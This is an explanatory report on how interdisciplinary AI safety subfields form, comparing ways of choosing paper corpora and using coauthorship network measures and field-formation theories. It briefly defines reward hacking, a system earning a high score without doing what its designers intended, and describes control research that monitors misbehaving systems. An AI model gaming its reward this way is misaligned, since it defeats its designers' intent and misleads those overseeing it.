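# How interdisciplinary subfields of AI safety form and where their expertise concentrates

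## What AI safety subfields are and how research fields are measured

AI safety is the research field that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) uses the term mainly for technical work that identifies and avoids unintended behaviour in AI systems, and acknowledges that the field's boundaries are fuzzy. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of ten AI conferences, uses a wider definition that includes work to align, understand or secure very capable AI so that it neither escapes human control nor helps anyone cause a catastrophe. By that definition, AI safety accounted for 0.5% of the papers those conferences accepted in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025.

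AI safety has several origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, begin with the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that machines far more intelligent than people could escape human control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned such worries into engineering problems, including reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces other origins to the ethics of technology, the social study of science, and safety engineering, which tries to prevent industrial accidents.

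AI safety has no official list of subfields, but the following division is common. The descriptions of alignment and control follow the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors.

- Alignment research tries to give AI systems the behaviour, goals and values that people intend, with methods from machine learning, economics and philosophy.
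- Scalable oversight, a branch of alignment, asks how people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones, and borrows from theoretical computer science and cognitive science.
- Control research monitors a finished system and intervenes when it misbehaves, much as control engineers keep a machine on course, and takes further ideas from computer security.
- Interpretability research turns the millions or billions of numbers inside a model into something a person can understand, with tools from machine learning, statistics and neuroscience.
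- Evaluation research measures what a model can do and tends to do, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and needs software testing, psychological measurement and biology.
- Machine-learning security, also called adversarial machine learning, studies attacks on models and defences against them, and joins computer security to machine learning.
- AI infrastructure security protects code, data centres and model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) against theft and sabotage, and comes out of information security and hardware engineering.
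- AI governance studies the laws, institutions and agreements that could steer AI, and draws on law, political science and economics.

*Our priority research areas*, a funding page of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), distinguishes two areas that are easy to confuse. Alignment is about designing systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, and control is about preventing such actions even when a system attempts them.

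Funders recruit for this work well outside machine learning. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation, listed cryptography, complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science in a call for alignment proposals. Complexity theory is the mathematical study of what computers can work out with limited resources. It is relevant to oversight because a weak supervisor checking a strong AI system resembles a weak verifier checking a powerful prover's claims, a problem theorists have long studied. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* calls for formal guarantees about when such supervision works. Cognitive science is relevant because human judgements of a model's output are used to train it. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* notes that limited attention and systematic biases can introduce errors into those judgements.

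There is less agreement on where AI safety ends. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attacks, and say misuse often falls in the overlap. CSET counts defence against deliberate attacks as safety research, under robustness. The Singapore agenda includes security but leaves out policy research. A broad definition is more useful for studying how disciplines meet, because a narrow one would exclude borderline cases before anyone had examined them.

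### Topics, communities and disciplines

People use the word "field" for a topic, a community or a discipline, and each can exist without the others. A topic is a set of problems that researchers recognise as belonging together. A community is a self-organising group of people who work on related topics and communicate through their own journals, conferences and seminars. *An empirical investigation of the Tribes and their Territories* (Colavizza, Franssen and van Leeuwen, 2018) calls such a group a specialism. A discipline has more institutional structure. Hammarfelt, in an encyclopedia article on the concept, stresses control over degrees, publication channels and a labour market. For example, physics departments award doctorates in physics and then hire people who hold them.

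Many research topics never acquire a community, and counting papers would not show which ones do. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) tracked co-authorship on 50 research topics. On 22 of them, researchers eventually joined into one densely connected group. On nine, they showed little or no sign of forming a large connected group, and the other 19 fell somewhere in between.

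AI ethics, a neighbour of AI safety, studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields and found shared concerns, including transparency and weak governance. But they classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the tensions between the fields. A language model scored the papers for engagement, and the lowest score means only that a paper doesn't mention the other field, so "disengaged" is a strong word for what may be neglect. Still, the result is consistent with two communities that share topics but mostly work separately.

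AI safety is not really a discipline of its own. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) described a nascent community that held regular workshops at the big AI conferences but had no independent conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose data run to July 2025, still found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety. Universities generally do not have AI safety departments either.

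AI safety is also larger than a typical research specialty. Hammarfelt reports an early estimate of about 100 authors per specialty and a later one of 250 to 600. Roytburg and Miller counted 1,233 authors in the proceedings of twelve conferences who had written at least two relevant papers and whose work matched safety keywords but no ethics keywords. That is two to five times the later estimate, and it excludes anyone who publishes elsewhere. The comparison is rough because specialty sizes vary widely between disciplines, but it supports treating AI safety as several communities.

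"Interdisciplinary" also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. The US National Academies' *Findings and Recommendations* defines interdisciplinary research as work that integrates the concepts, methods or data of two or more bodies of specialised knowledge, often to solve a problem beyond the scope of any one. Hammarfelt uses "multidisciplinary" for cases where several disciplines study the same subject with little integration. An interdisciplinary subfield is therefore a community, smaller than a discipline, whose members combine the methods of two or more disciplines to study a shared topic. Suppose security engineers and machine-learning researchers both study how to fool an image classifier, but each group keeps to its own conferences. They become an interdisciplinary subfield once they use each other's methods, judge each other's papers and train students who can use both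 sets of methods.

### Four kinds of evidence

The science of science is the quantitative study of how research is organised and develops. It draws on records of researchers' papers, grants and jobs. Four kinds of record matter most for studying how a subfield forms.

Coauthorship is the most direct record of collaboration, because two people named on a paper have usually both worked on it. Roytburg and Miller prefer it to citations for that reason. But it misses advice, arguments, shared offices and other contact that doesn't lead to a joint paper, and in AI safety it misses a lot. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions and found a close-knit community with its own jargon. Little of that activity leads to a conference paper.

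Citations show how ideas move between researchers who may never meet. CSET groups publications into clusters by their citation links and then looks for clusters on safety problems. Colavizza and colleagues use a related method, bibliographic coupling, which connects two papers when their reference lists overlap. But researchers may cite a paper because they built on it, because they disagree with it or just to be polite, and citation data do not show which. *Social Physics* (2026) adds that citation counts depend on the field and the year, that databases cover some literatures better than others, and that impact is not the same as quality.

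Grants are dated, so an analyst can check whether they came before or after a burst of papers. Even grants that came first may not have caused the growth, since the funder may have spotted a topic that was already growing. Grant records also omit what companies spend on their own staff. A call for proposals like CIFAR's suggests which disciplines a funder hopes to attract, but only the list of awards would identify those that answered.

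The last kind of data covers careers and places, and comes from affiliations on papers, staff pages, job histories and headcounts. It shows where people work and, over time, how they move. It is poor evidence of what a person can do, and it reflects the bias of whoever drew up the list. For example, the contributors to the Singapore agenda came from 13 countries, but a large share of them work at Singaporean institutions. The meeting took place in Singapore, so its guest list does not show how expertise is distributed around the world.

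### A toy coauthorship network

Five invented papers can illustrate the basic measures. Ana, Ben and Chloe are security researchers, while Dev, Eva, Femi, Gus and Hana work in machine learning.

| Paper | Authors | New links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Ana–Ben, Ana–Chloe, Ben–Chloe |
| 2 | Ana, Ben | none |
| 3 | Chloe, Dev | Chloe–Dev |
| 4 | Dev, Eva, Femi | Dev–Eva, Dev–Femi, Eva–Femi |
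| 5 | Gus, Hana | Gus–Hana |

In a coauthorship network, each researcher is a node, and a link joins any two who have written a paper together. This network has eight nodes and eight links. Paper 2 repeats the collaboration between Ana and Ben, so it adds no link, though some analysts would give that link more weight.

A component is a set of researchers who can all reach one another along links. Here, Gus and Hana form one component, and the other six people form a larger one, which holds 75% of the authors. Network researchers call the largest component "giant" once it holds most of a field. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) treats the appearance of a giant component as a sign that a field has formed.

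The shortest path between two people is the smallest number of links connecting them. Ana reaches Eva in three steps, through Chloe and Dev, but cannot reach Gus. Within the larger component, the average distance is 1.8 steps. By comparison, *An Analysis of the Abstracts Presented at the Annual Meetings of the Society for Neuroscience from 2001 to 2006* reports an average distance of about six between connected authors.

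Chloe and Dev plainly matter more to this network than their colleagues do, and betweenness centrality expresses how much. For a researcher v,

B(v) = Σ σ(s,t | v) / σ(s,t),

where the sum runs over every pair of other researchers s and t that a path connects, σ(s,t) is the number of shortest paths between them, and σ(s,t | v) is the number of those that pass through v. Chloe lies on the only shortest path from Ana or Ben to Dev, Eva or Femi. That makes six pairs, so B = 6. Dev also scores 6, and everyone else scores 0. Now let Ana and Dev write a sixth paper. Ana no longer needs Chloe to reach the machine-learning side, and Ben has two equally short routes to each of the three people there, one through Ana and one through Chloe. Each of those three pairs gives Chloe half a point, and her score drops from 6 to 1.5. One paper has removed three quarters of the network's dependence on her.

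A simpler measure, degree, counts a person's links. Chloe has three and Ana has two. *Characterizing the field of Atomic Layer Deposition*, a study of a technique for making thin films, warns that degree is misleading when a paper has very many authors. A paper with 100 authors creates 4,950 links and gives each author 99 collaborators, some of whom they may never have spoken to.

Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same community. In the original five-paper network, seven of the eight links do so (all but the one between Chloe and Dev), so homophily is 87.5%. We need a baseline to judge whether that is high.

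The null model for comparison keeps the network's links fixed and assigns the three "security" labels and five "machine learning" labels at random. Across the 56 possible assignments, an average of 46% of links join people with the same label. Only two assignments reach 87.5%: the real one and the one that makes Dev, Eva and Femi the security group. Random labelling would therefore produce a division this strong about 3.6% of the time.

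Roytburg and Miller run this label shuffle on their own data, along with a second null model that keeps each person's number of links but redraws who is linked to whom. A paper with three or more authors links all of them to one another, and redrawing the links breaks up these clusters, so part of any excess over the second model may reflect the habit of writing in teams. In the toy network, for example, paper 4 alone supplies three of the seven same-community links.

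This report asks two questions about AI safety. The first is what makes separate groups become one subfield. In the toy example, this means asking what led Chloe and Dev to write paper 3 and what it would take to bring in Gus and Hana. The second is why the people with the skills end up in so few places. If we listed an employer and a city beside each AI safety researcher's name, the same few employers and cities would recur.

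## How the choice of papers and people changes the result

Anyone who wants to count AI safety researchers or map who works with whom must first choose a corpus, which is the set of papers, people or organisations to treat as the field. Published corpora range from 61 papers to roughly 56,000, and most come from one of five methods.

### Five ways to choose the papers

One method starts from CSET's citation clusters, which together make up its Map of Science. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched it for work on robustness (making systems hold up under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability, and reward learning, in which a system infers its goal from people instead of receiving a fixed one. They took four steps:

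1. They listed keywords such as "adversarial example" and "inverse reinforcement learning". They left out "distributional shift", which is common all over machine learning.
2. They kept clusters where at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. This gave 42 clusters.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept the 13 clusters that seemed to be about safety.
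4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from those 13, and dropped any cluster where fewer than 40% of papers were relevant. Eight remained.

The eight clusters held 15,197 papers. Clusters made up mostly of AI papers held over 1.9 million, so safety came to less than 1% of AI research. Multiplying each of the eight clusters' size by its estimated relevance suggests that about 12,700 of the 15,197 papers were about safety. The relevance estimates are rough. For one reward-learning cluster, the main text gives 81% and the appendix gives 56%.

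Clusters can catch relevant papers that use unexpected vocabulary. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* used them for that reason, and because generic words like "safety" and "security" make poor search terms. But each cluster is included or excluded as a whole. Toner and Acharya found another cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk and the future of AI, and described it separately because most of it wasn't technical. That cluster contained *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so their main corpus lacks one of the field's best-known papers.

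An automatic classifier labels each paper individually. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that publishes data on research, built one based on the definition in its *How we define AI safety tools*. The definition covers research on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. It includes robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment and monitoring, but excludes most public policy research, research agendas and most work on privacy.

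ETO staff labelled 2,806 articles as relevant or not from their titles and abstracts. They then wrote 83 simple rules, mostly keyword matches, trained a statistical model on the labels those rules produced, and ran it over the English-language AI articles in a collection of more than 280 million scholarly works. ETO's *Documentation* reports a precision of 73.1% (the share of flagged articles that are relevant) and a recall of 79.8% (the share of relevant articles that are flagged). If those rates held everywhere, a set of 30,000 flagged articles would include about 8,000 irrelevant ones and leave out about 5,600 relevant ones. The total would still be close to the true number of relevant articles, about 27,500, but a list of authors drawn from the set could include people who don't work on the subject and omit people who do.

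The rates may not hold across ETO's full collection. ETO drew its labelled articles partly from conferences and workshops relevant to safety. Safety papers are rarer in the full collection, so false alarms could be a bigger share of what the model flags there. People also disagree about the labels. When a second group of researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, the two sets matched 75% of the time.

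A keyword search is much easier to repeat. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus, a large commercial index of academic literature, for papers with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 608 records from 1995 to 20 June 2025. This method misses researchers who use other terms for the problem. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), which Toner and Acharya list as a foundational robustness paper, has neither phrase in its title or abstract. About 82% of the 608 records date from the last five years, but a phrase search cannot distinguish growth in the research from wider use of the phrase.

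A systematic review combines a broad search with close reading. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched the Scopus and Web of Science indexes for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and with words for the stages of a system's life. The search returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by snowball sampling, following citations outward from 11 influential papers. They screened titles and abstracts, then full texts, and rejected papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use. They kept 383, or 14%.

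Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's search closed on 1 November 2023 and missed most preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. For their later comparison with AI ethics, they added papers from 35 labs and from individual researchers, up to July 2025, and the corpus grew from 383 papers to 1,780. Some of the added papers were newer, but the increase suggests that a search of academic indexes misses a lot of what safety labs write.

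Hand-picked reading lists are the smallest corpora. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, from the policy think tank IAPS, covers 61 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. A list like this is useful for finding out what those companies study, but not which employers hold the expertise, because the analysts picked the employers first.

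### Why the totals and trends disagree

Subject matter accounts for much of the difference in size. Toner and Acharya's largest cluster is almost entirely about adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. It has 4,406 papers, seven times as many as the whole Scopus corpus. The fast-growing clusters that ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* highlights are about data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and inputs unlike the training data. Many people who write such papers would not call themselves AI safety researchers.

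A 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, defines safety more narrowly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019. The model classed 2,328 papers as safety, with fairness in a separate category and explainability and reliability in another.

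| Source | Method | Period | Papers | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Automatic classifier | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | Most policy work, forum posts, papers with no English title or abstract |
| Toner and Acharya | Citation clusters | Up to 2021 | 15,197 | Non-technical work, papers scattered across other clusters |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Language model | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | Workshops, preprints, forum posts |
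| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | Review plus papers from labs | To July 2025 | 1,780 | Forum posts, labs not on the list |
| Azmi and colleagues | Two search phrases | 1995 to June 2025 | 608 | Safety work under any other name |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Systematic review | To November 2023 | 383 | Most preprints, forum posts |
| IAPS | Hand selection | January 2022 to July 2024 | 61 | Everyone outside three companies |

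The choice of corpus also affects whether AI safety seems to be gaining on the rest of AI. ETO's first analysis counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. Annual output grew by 315% over that period, but safety was only about 2% of AI research. Safety articles averaged 33 citations, against 16 for AI articles in general. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Growth was 312%, and safety's share was still about 2%. Safety articles averaged 28 citations, against 16 for AI articles in general.

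The current page, ETO's *AI safety*, covers 2019–2024 and gives no world total, but it lists 11,829 articles with an American author and puts them at 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles. The same calculation on ETO's page for AI as a whole gives about 1.8 million, so safety's share is now about 3%. Some of that rise may come from better data, since ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions changes to how it classifies research fields. American safety articles are still cited more than American AI articles generally, with an average of 48 citations against 34.

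The conference count rises much more steeply, from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The two trends are compatible because the counts cover different research. ETO's definition includes a large body of robustness and fairness research that was growing along with the rest of AI. The conference count mostly covers newer topics that started from almost nothing, at three venues where researchers take up new topics quickly. Broad safety research has grown about as fast as AI research overall, while the part most concerned with advanced systems has grown far faster.

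Safety research's share of AI papers also depends on which papers are included in the total. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classes 1,178 of 9,439 papers, or 12%, as safety and reliability research, but all of those papers are about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The 12% is not comparable with ETO's 3%, which is a share of all AI articles in ETO's collection, including those on medical applications.

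A corpus can also leave out most of a subfield's work. The conference count has 657 papers on interpretability but only nine on control and 26 on policy and governance. Much of the control research may have appeared in preprints, reports and blog posts instead, so the low count doesn't show that little of it exists.

### How the choice of people changes a network

After choosing papers, an analyst often drops some of their authors. Azmi and colleagues required authors to have at least two papers to be included in their coauthorship network. Roytburg and Miller did the same in their study of 6,442 papers, which left them with 4,564 authors, 22% of the original number. They did this because a network full of one-time authors is too sparse to analyse.

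In the five-paper toy network, such a rule keeps Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, who have two papers each, and removes Eva, Femi, Gus and Hana, who have one each. The share of authors in the largest component then rises from 75% to 100%. Homophily falls from 87.5% to 75%, because three of the four remaining links join security researchers to each other and the fourth joins Chloe and Dev, who are from different fields. The network looks more connected and less divided by field, although nobody has collaborated any differently.

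The rule also removed four of the five machine-learning researchers. Real filters may have a similar bias, because someone from another discipline who tries out a new topic often starts with a single paper. But keeping everyone includes some one-time authors who never return. The safest course is to run the analysis with and without the filter and check whether the conclusion changes.

### Errors that the counts share

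Most of these corpora miss work that never becomes a formal paper. ETO warns in its documentation that companies and armed forces may never write up some of their research, and it cannot estimate how much. Indexes may also skip papers that a company posts only on its own website. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* had to collect papers from such sites directly.

*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* combines preprints with posts from the Alignment Forum, a site for research discussion. When the researchers mapped the texts by similarity of content, posts and preprints formed a continuum. Leaving out the posts therefore removes research on the same subjects as the preprints. This probably affects alignment more than machine-learning security, whose researchers can publish at established conferences.

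ETO's count also misses some Chinese work, because it includes only papers with an English title or abstract and its data sources lack many journals that appear only in China. Toner and Acharya had access to a large Chinese database and tried Chinese translations of their keywords, but found no additional clusters. They inferred that Chinese safety researchers either published in English or cited enough English-language work to appear in the same clusters. This was reassuring in 2022, but ETO and many other organisations outside China have since lost access to some Chinese sources, so the check would be harder to repeat.

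Misidentified authors affect a network much more than a paper count. Databases sometimes split one author into two because the name appears in different forms. Suppose an index lists Chloe under her full name on paper 1 and under an initial on paper 3. The toy network then has nine apparent authors, and its link between security and machine learning disappears. The largest component drops from 75% of authors to 44%. A minimum of two papers per author would remove both entries for Chloe. The reverse mistake, merging two people with the same name, can create a false connection between fields.

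Most databases also undercount recent work, because indexes take time to add new papers. ETO's rule of thumb is that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete. Growth rates calculated through those years will tend to be too low, and new papers have had little time to attract citations.

### When AI writes the papers

Until recently, a research paper was decent evidence that its authors understood the subject, because it was hard to produce one without understanding. AI has weakened that link. The effect is clear at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the kind of theory that scalable oversight research borrows. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026, and the public list for 2027 has 1,665.

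In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers blame AI tools that let people solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. They had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions and received more, despite a new limit of five per author. STOC's call for papers also requires all authors to be human, put their names on the submission, post it publicly and disclose any substantive use of AI.

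STOC requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work on camera. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but a human author must give the talk. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, however strong the paper is technically. In effect, STOC now tests separately for the understanding that a paper used to imply, but someone counting papers in a database can't check for it.

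Machine learning has the same problem on a larger scale. STOC's organisers report that ICLR, one of the three conferences in the LessWrong count, received 20,000 submissions for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. According to ICLR, about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference. Reviewers accepted these papers at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee, but some were excellent.

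For 2027, ICLR allows each author only one submission that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. Its organisers acknowledge that this may constrain established interdisciplinary researchers who have published elsewhere. So a rule that limits low-quality papers could also reduce the number of people recorded as arriving from other disciplines.

AI-generated content has affected AI safety too. *An analysis of AI generated content*, by the chairs of an interpretability workshop, reports that submissions more than doubled in seven months. Although the chairs are specialists, they often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed.

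Coauthorship data may also become less reliable. ICLR's organisers worry that qualified reviewers will offer newcomers "gift authorships", putting their names on work they did not contribute to. In a coauthorship network, these would look like real collaborations between experts and outsiders. AI can also hide interdisciplinary work from the network. A security researcher who once needed a machine-learning colleague may now use a model for that half of the work, so the paper adds no link between the two fields. The size of both effects is unclear.

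ETO's figures stop at 2024, before the recent surge in submissions, so they are still reasonable evidence of how the field grew. Counts from 2026 need more caution. The three conferences accepted 744 safety papers in 2025, and two of them accepted 999 in 2026, but the number of human experts didn't necessarily rise by a third. Headcounts and job histories are now better evidence of how many people can do the work.

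## How separate research groups grow into one field

Research fields often start as small groups that study similar problems without working together. In some fields, the groups later begin to share coauthors, until most researchers belong to one connected network. Bettencourt and Kaiser found this change in all nine fields they studied, from cosmic strings, a topic in theoretical physics with 2,292 authors, to nanotechnology, with 333,990. They also found that the number of links between authors followed a simple formula as each field grew.

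### How links multiply

The formula needs two running totals. N is the number of people who have published in the field so far, and E is the number of pairs who have written a paper together. The two totals roughly follow

E = c·N^α

where c is a constant that differs between fields and α is the densification exponent. If α is 1, doubling the authors doubles the links. If α is above 1, links grow faster than authors. In the nine fields, α ranged from 1.05 to 1.38.

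Each link gives a coauthor to two people, so the average number of coauthors is

k = 2E/N = 2c·N^(α−1)

At one point Bettencourt and Kaiser describe E as links per author, but this formula works only if E is the total.

For quantum computing, c is 0.38 and α is 1.22. With 171 authors, the formula predicts about 201 links and an average of 2·0.38·171^0.22 ≈ 2.36 coauthors each, compared with a measured average of 2.85. Doubling the number of authors multiplies the predicted average by 2^0.22, or about 1.16, so it would be 2.74 for 342 authors. For the 7,518 authors in the field when the data end in 2005, the predicted average is 5.4.

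"Densification" is a slightly misleading name, because although people gain coauthors as the field grows, each has written with a smaller share of its members. The 201 links among 171 people are 1.4% of all possible pairs, while the predicted links among 7,518 authors are less than 0.1%.

### When the groups join up

If links form at random between people, a giant component appears once the average person has more than one link. Lietz (2016), in *Scale-Free Identity*, credits this result to Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi. Coauthorship networks usually need more links per person because many of their links are redundant. For example, a three-author paper creates three links, although two would connect its authors.

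The table shows how large each field was when its separate research groups began to connect. The cold fusion figure comes from *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008), an earlier report on eight fields.

| Field | α | Authors at the transition | Average coauthors at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold fusion | 0.99 | No transition | – |
| H5N1 influenza | 1.05 | 18 | 3.67 |
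| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | 157 | 4.01 |
| Quantum computing | 1.22 | 171 | 2.85 |
| Sustainability science | 1.27 | 6,285 | 3.05 |
| Nanotechnology | 1.36 | 1,460 | 3.72 |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.38 | 114 | 1.65 |

There is no standard number of researchers that turns a topic into a field. The transition is also only the start of the process, and most people join the largest component later. A line that Bettencourt and Kaiser fitted across their nine fields implies that this component would hold only about 11% of the authors in a 171-author field at the transition.

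Some of the numbers should be treated with caution. Bettencourt and Kaiser write that the formula tends to underestimate the average number of coauthors in small networks, but in their results it overestimates that number at the transition in five of the nine fields. For H5N1 influenza it predicts 7.44 coauthors, twice the measured figure. The H5N1 data set also grew from 604 publications in the 2008 report to 86,885 in the 2015 paper, yet both give α as 1.05, so it is unclear which data that exponent describes.

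Their most ambitious claim is that the transition follows the same mathematical laws in all nine fields, much as liquids with different boiling points follow the same laws near those points. They call the evidence for this suggestive, and the patterns near the transition are noisy in most of the fields. The claim that the number of links grows faster than the number of authors has much better support.

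### From scattered groups to a dense core

Lee, Goh and colleagues (2010), in *Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution*, followed network science, the study of networks of all kinds, month by month from June 1998 to December 2008. They studied 5,008 papers, written by 6,816 authors, that cited at least one of five early works.

At first, small groups formed separately. Some then joined into a giant component shaped like a tree, with groups arranged along branches and few links between branches. The average distance between two people grew as the branches lengthened. From 2004, new collaborations connected distant branches. The average distance eventually settled at about seven steps, even as the component grew to include almost half the authors.

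Only 2.8% of new links joined two separate components, as Chloe and Dev's paper does in the toy network. Another 4.7% joined two people who were already in the same component but had never written together. The remaining links repeated an old collaboration, attached a newcomer to an existing group or started a new group. In late 2003, a single four-author paper merged a sizeable component into the largest one.

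Researchers also tended to choose coauthors close to them in the network. When two established researchers wrote together, they already had a coauthor in common 47% of the time, compared with 1.5% for random pairs. In Lee and colleagues' computer model, weakening this preference eliminated the tree stage, and the network became tangled almost at once.

Lee and colleagues point to a conference or a joint project near each turning point, beginning with a 2001 meeting in Kiel. The evidence that the conferences caused the changes is weak, because nobody checked how many similar meetings had no effect. The evidence is stronger for COSIN, a European research project on networks, because its members wrote the two papers that closed the first large loop in early 2004.

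*Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* tested the same sequence on 50 topics in condensed matter physics. Software had identified the topics from the wording of 189,000 preprints, without any information about authors. The 22 topics that became densely connected went through all three stages, and the average distance between their authors first rose and then fell. Another 17 topics stopped at the tree stage.

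Some fields start out connected. In peridynamics, a theory of how solid materials deform and crack, authors formed a single connected group until 2005, according to *The Evolution of the Peridynamics Community in Its First Quarter Century* (2026). By 2024 the field had 280 separate components, although the largest held 1,650 people. Isolated groups keep appearing in mature fields too. *The structure of segregation in co-authorship networks* (2022) counted 75,168 components in computer science in 2006 and 118,074 in 2014, while the largest component grew even faster.

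### Fields that did not join up

Cold fusion is the supposed production of nuclear fusion near room temperature. Experimenters in Utah announced it to great excitement, and by 2005 the field had 871 publications by 1,637 authors. But its α was 0.99 ± 0.02, and no giant component formed. Bettencourt and Kaiser attribute this to the lack of solid proof that the effect existed, which left small groups pursuing incompatible lines of work.

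Paper counts would have given a different impression at the time. Ackermann (2006), in *Failed information epidemics*, describes cold fusion as a case where one exciting report sets off a very rapid burst of papers, which dies away when the finding does not hold up. The network measure seems to have distinguished this burst from a lasting field. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, suggest that "pathological" fields never make the transition, but cold fusion was the only such field in their data.

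The history of quantum computing suggests that shared ideas matter in scientifically sound fields as well. Before 1994–95, the field grew slightly but did not densify, which the 2008 report attributes to the lack of a shared conceptual framework. It began to densify around the time researchers found important quantum algorithms.

The failures among the 50 physics topics are harder to interpret. The study's text reports nine, but its topic-by-topic table lists 11, the number needed to bring the total to 50. Three of the 11 are probably not real topics, because the software found fewer than 100 papers on each. A fourth consists of review articles that share phrases like "recent work" but not a subject.

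That leaves seven real topics. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the Web of Science index, which covers experimental work better, three of the seven developed a dense core and one reached the tree stage. The other three, microscopy, quantum oscillators and disordered systems, still had no giant component. Some of the apparent failures therefore came from missing papers. AI safety could likewise look fragmented in an index that omits work from companies and forums.

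Research groups that have joined into one field can also separate again. Lee and colleagues removed any link between authors that was not renewed within two years. In network science, a core of 10–20% of authors survived, although most of its members changed between 2006 and 2008. In two older physics topics, fractal surface growth and self-organised criticality, the core shrank to less than 1% of authors. Both topics were still gaining new papers and authors, so publication counts would not have shown the decline.

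### Leaders, resources, meetings and recruits

Coauthorship data can date the moment when groups join up, but they say little about why it happened. Sociologists have tried to explain it with case histories. Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, examined the phage group, biologists who worked on viruses that infect bacteria and helped to found molecular biology. Mullins later applied the resulting model to groups of theorists in American sociology. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, summarises its four stages:

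1. In the normal stage, people work on similar problems with little coordination.
2. In the network stage, pairs and threes stay in regular contact, gather around a promising result and recruit one another.
3. In the cluster stage, students and colleagues collect around key figures at one or a few institutions. The group becomes aware of itself and often acquires a name.
4. In the specialty stage, the students find jobs elsewhere, and institutions train and hire people specifically for the subject.

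Mullins thought that most groups fail, and that a successful one needs a research programme, someone to organise it, a place to train students, and money. Harvey objects that Mullins never explains how some scientists get these resources and others don't, and that only a few unsystematic examples support the general model.

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, compare new fields to political movements. They make four propositions, which Muehlhauser (2014) quotes in full in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. A movement is more likely to arise when high-status researchers are unhappy with the mainstream. It is more likely to succeed if it has access to funding, jobs and prestige, if its members have places to spend time with potential recruits, and if they present their ideas in terms that matter to people already in the field.

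The interview appeared on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation with an interest in the answer. Frickel was cautious about using the theory as a recipe and said it was still being developed. Most of the evidence came from detailed studies of single movements, and Frickel wanted comparisons across disciplines and countries.

Network measures capture only some of these ingredients.

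| Ingredient | What coauthorship shows | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Well-connected authors, but not organisers who rarely publish | Interviews and histories |
| Resources | Almost nothing | Grants, budgets and job advertisements |
| Meeting places | Sometimes a burst of new links after an event | Attendance lists and office locations |
| Recruits | New authors and their first coauthors | Doctorates and job histories |
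| A shared programme | Nothing directly | The content of papers and their citations |

For a network to densify (α > 1), later arrivals must bring more links than earlier ones, or people already in the field must form new links with each other. Preferential attachment, the tendency of newcomers to link to people who already have many links, is not enough by itself. *Clique Densification in Networks* (2023) points out that if each newcomer brings the same number of links, links and authors grow at the same rate, even when every newcomer links to somebody famous.

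### Other explanations for a giant component

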